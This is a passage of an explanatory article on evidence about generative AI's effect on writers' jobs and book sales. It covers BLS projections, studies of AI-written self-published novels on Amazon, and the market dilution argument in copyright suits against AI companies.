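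About 65% of these writers are self-employed, and the figures contain very little information about them. The bureau's median pay of $76,910 covers only employees. A freelancer whose income has halved may still count as one working writer, so the number of jobs could stay level while most of the profession became poorer. The category also combines copywriters and bloggers with novelists and screenwriters, so a gain in one group could mask a loss in another.

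The bureau's method is also deliberately cautious. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains that the method assumes technology will change at about the same pace as in the past, and isn't designed to capture extremely rapid change. The paper gives the example of digital cameras replacing film. The bureau projected that photo-processing jobs would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014, but they fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, however, the bureau correctly declined to assume that self-driving trucks would soon replace drivers.

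Total employment could also hold steady while the mix of people hired changes. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) summarizes payroll research on the occupations most exposed to AI, in which employment fell sharply for early-career workers compared with older workers and was broadly stable for experienced workers. Some economists attribute the fall in entry-level hiring to the wider economy instead. If AI is responsible and writing follows the same pattern, established writers could keep their jobs while beginners struggle to find a first one.

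Jobs can also change without disappearing. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to classify the tasks in 9.4 million American job ads from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, employers asked for fewer tasks that AI could speed up. About 52% of that decline came from hiring for different jobs, and 39% from changing the tasks within similar jobs. The study covers the whole economy, but a company could easily change a staff writer's job in the same way, keeping her title but giving her AI drafts to check.

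### Self-published novels

The most detailed evidence on books comes from *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four researchers had earlier run the blind test in which readers compared human and AI imitations of acclaimed authors. For this paper they studied sales, using daily Amazon figures that one of the five largest American publishers supplied.

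The researchers took all the self-published genre fiction released as e-books between January 2023 and March 2026 and removed titles that had hardly sold. They drew a random sample, balanced by genre and release date, which came to 14,419 titles with usable sales data. They ran the full text of each book through the AI detector Pangram, which divides a chapter into short passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram didn't label as human-written.

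| Passages flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% ("light AI text") | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("substantial AI text") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, a book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as a book with none. Such books were also scarcer among the best-selling 5%, making up 10% of that group. But their share of copies sold grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

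A high score doesn't show whether a model drafted the book or only reworked it, and the group with no AI text may include some books whose AI text Pangram missed.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that new books have diluted the market, so each book earns less because the number of books has grown faster than readers' spending. They report that between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold.

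Those multiples exaggerate the problem, because the sample contains no books released before 2023. Every book in it was new in the first quarter, but most were old three years later, and old books usually sell less. Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. In the thirteenth quarter, the 1,300 books released so far earn $340,000. Revenue per book has dropped from $1,000 to about $260, even though the number of new books per quarter and the earnings of each new book haven't changed.

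Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem in another comparison by counting only what each book earns from pre-orders and its first 90 days or so on sale. They then compare books released in 2023 with books released in 2025. Because every book has the same amount of time to sell, the age of the catalog doesn't affect the comparison.

Revenue per book still fell in six of the eight genres. It rose by 21% in the group that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, and by 4% in science fiction. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven genres and rose only in the fantasy group, by 35%. Since books that people apparently wrote themselves also earned less in most genres, the thousands of poorly selling AI books were not the only reason the average fell.

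AI text also appeared later in the fantasy group than in the others, and there was less of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that AI, not a slump in the whole market, explains the losses in other genres. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on one group of genres, and fantasy may simply have become more popular. Science fiction fits the argument less well. Books with substantial AI text gained top sales ranks especially fast there, yet revenue per book fell only for books with no AI text and rose slightly overall.

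Revenue per book rose in 2024, with or without AI text, then fell in 2025. AI text was spreading the whole time, so something else must have affected sales in at least one of those years. More people may also have been publishing novels without AI, which would also lower earnings per book. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational, meaning that they show revenue fell where AI text spread, but not that AI text caused the fall.

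Another result suggests that dilution might work through Kindle Unlimited, an Amazon subscription that lets readers borrow as many books as they like. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, and Amazon pays authors from a shared fund according to the pages subscribers read. In genres where more books were in the program, the sales lead of books with no AI text over books with substantial AI text was about 8.5 percentage points smaller. But those genres may differ from the rest in other ways.

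Some authors have done very well with AI. The researchers were able to follow 824 authors after they released a book with substantial AI text. Of these, 385 released more such books, and 287 of those 385 published faster than before. The most successful byline brought in $1.7 million from eight titles within a year, before Amazon took its share. One novel sold 80,431 copies. Coral Hart's approach looks less profitable per book. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times report that she sold roughly 50,000 copies in a year across more than 200 novels, an average of at most about 250 copies each.

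### Phrases that occur in only a few books

Chakrabarty and colleagues also calculated what percentage of the words in each best-selling book in their sample belonged to rare expressions. They define a rare expression as a string of at least five words that appears in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture."

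| Group of 200 books | Words in rare expressions |
|---|---|
| Best sellers with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| Self-published best sellers with no AI text | 37.2% |
| Novels that won or were nominated for literary awards | 19.1% |

Among books with AI text, a tenfold increase in revenue was associated with a 7.6 percentage point increase in the share of rare expressions. The researchers found no reliable link among books with no AI text, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

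The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't establish that successful AI novels are stitched together from other people's books, because it finds overlap with books in general and doesn't trace any phrase to a source. The matching books could also be AI-written, since a model may give the same phrases to several novelists who use it. On this measure, the two kinds of self-published best seller also differ much less from each other than either does from the award-winning novels. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the kind of fiction, since genre writers have long shared stock gestures and similes.

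### More books and the same authors

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about books. They studied Amazon e-books of all kinds, including travel guides and self-help. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Using the AI-text detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews, they found AI text in almost none of the books from before 2023 and in more than 60% by the end of the period.

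Few people read most of these additional books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that books with AI text will collect 61% fewer reader ratings over six years than books without it that have the same category and release date. Most of the gap is because less successful and less experienced authors are more likely to use AI, but an author's books with AI text also tend to do worse than the same author's books without it.

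But some of the extra books find readers. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value people get from books beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily they assume readers swap one book for another. In a later version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they describe the gain only as modest.

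They also find no sign that AI has driven established authors out. Authors who were publishing before language models arrived have released more books since 2024, and their output without AI text has held steady. Illustrators seem to have reacted differently. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, an online community for illustrators, and found that illustrators whose subjects had attracted more AI images cut their uploads more.

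Both studies of books could be right, because they measure different things. An author might keep publishing two novels a year while earning less from each, since many novelists never earned much and have other reasons to continue. Reimers and Waldfogel would then find no displacement, while Chakrabarty and colleagues would find dilution. When a reader buys a cheap AI mystery instead of a human-written one, consumer surplus includes the reader's small gain but not the novelist's lost sale.

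The two studies disagree only about how human-written books are doing. Reimers and Waldfogel find that interest in these books, judged by ratings, has stayed about the same, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues find that they earn less. Ratings don't measure revenue, and Reimers and Waldfogel had to estimate how many more ratings recent books would receive. They also cover many categories besides genre fiction. But they find that weaker authors adopt AI more often. If those authors leave the group with no AI text, its average earnings should rise, so the fall that Chakrabarty and colleagues report is harder to dismiss as a change in who belongs to the group.

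### The market dilution argument in court

Falling revenue per book matters in court because authors are suing AI companies for copying their books to train models. The companies rely on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. When judges decide whether a use is fair, they consider how it affects the market for the copied work.

In copyright cases, market harm usually means that people buy the copy instead of the original. Few readers would use a chatbot that way, so authors have a broader argument, called market dilution. Suppose a company copies thousands of romance novels to train a model, people use the model to produce romance novels almost for free, and the new books take sales from the old ones, even if they don't copy a sentence from anyone. On this argument, the company infringed copyright when it copied the novels for training, and the many competing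 books are evidence of the harm.

In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that this argument could decide such cases, but he ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had offered no real evidence of dilution. He wanted to know whether AI books and human-written books compete in the same markets, and how much that competition affects sales. The US Copyright Office has also endorsed the argument. Chakrabarty and colleagues, one of whom is a professor of copyright law, present their results as an answer to the judge's questions.

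Their results help the authors' side, but they don't connect the harm to the copying. If a model trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright books could produce equally salable romances, novelists would lose the same income without any infringement. To show that copying caused their losses, the authors would need evidence that training on their books made the competing novels more successful. The rare-phrase result is only weak evidence of this, since nobody has traced the phrases to the training data.

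Two days before the Meta ruling, Judge William Alsup rejected the dilution argument in a case against Anthropic. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria thought the comparison was flawed because no group of schoolchildren could produce books nearly as fast as a model.

### Copywriters, genre novelists and literary novelists

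The evidence of lost work is clearest for writers of blog posts and product descriptions. Their clients mostly want usable text and don't care who wrote it, so they can quickly replace a freelancer with a chatbot, and authorship offers the freelancer no protection. The studies of freelance platforms agree that work has declined but disagree about how much, and many freelancers report that their incomes have fallen. Copywriters with regular clients and specialist knowledge may be safer, but few of them find work on the platforms that researchers study.

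Self-published genre novelists face a different threat, competition for attention from a fast-growing number of similar books. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures show about three times as many new romances and mysteries in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022. Earnings per book appear to have fallen, probably in part because of AI. Novelists have not lost commissions to chatbots, and readers do care who wrote a book, at least enough to follow a favorite author. The authors most likely to gain are those who can publish quickly without losing their readers, while slower novelists depend on readers being willing to wait.

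There is hardly any direct evidence about literary novelists. Only about 0.3% of the books in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample came from traditional publishers, and the study excluded literary fiction except where it overlapped with general and contemporary novels. Amazon's broad category of literature and fiction grew by only about 30% between those peak months. People who buy a literary novel often want that particular writer's next book, and a cheaper novel by someone else doesn't replace it. A fall in literary novelists' sales could also have causes unrelated to AI, such as less review coverage or competition from television.

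Many literary novelists depend on income from translation and copywriting, the kinds of writing that clients have cut back on most. These novelists could lose the income that supports their fiction even if the fiction sells as well as before.
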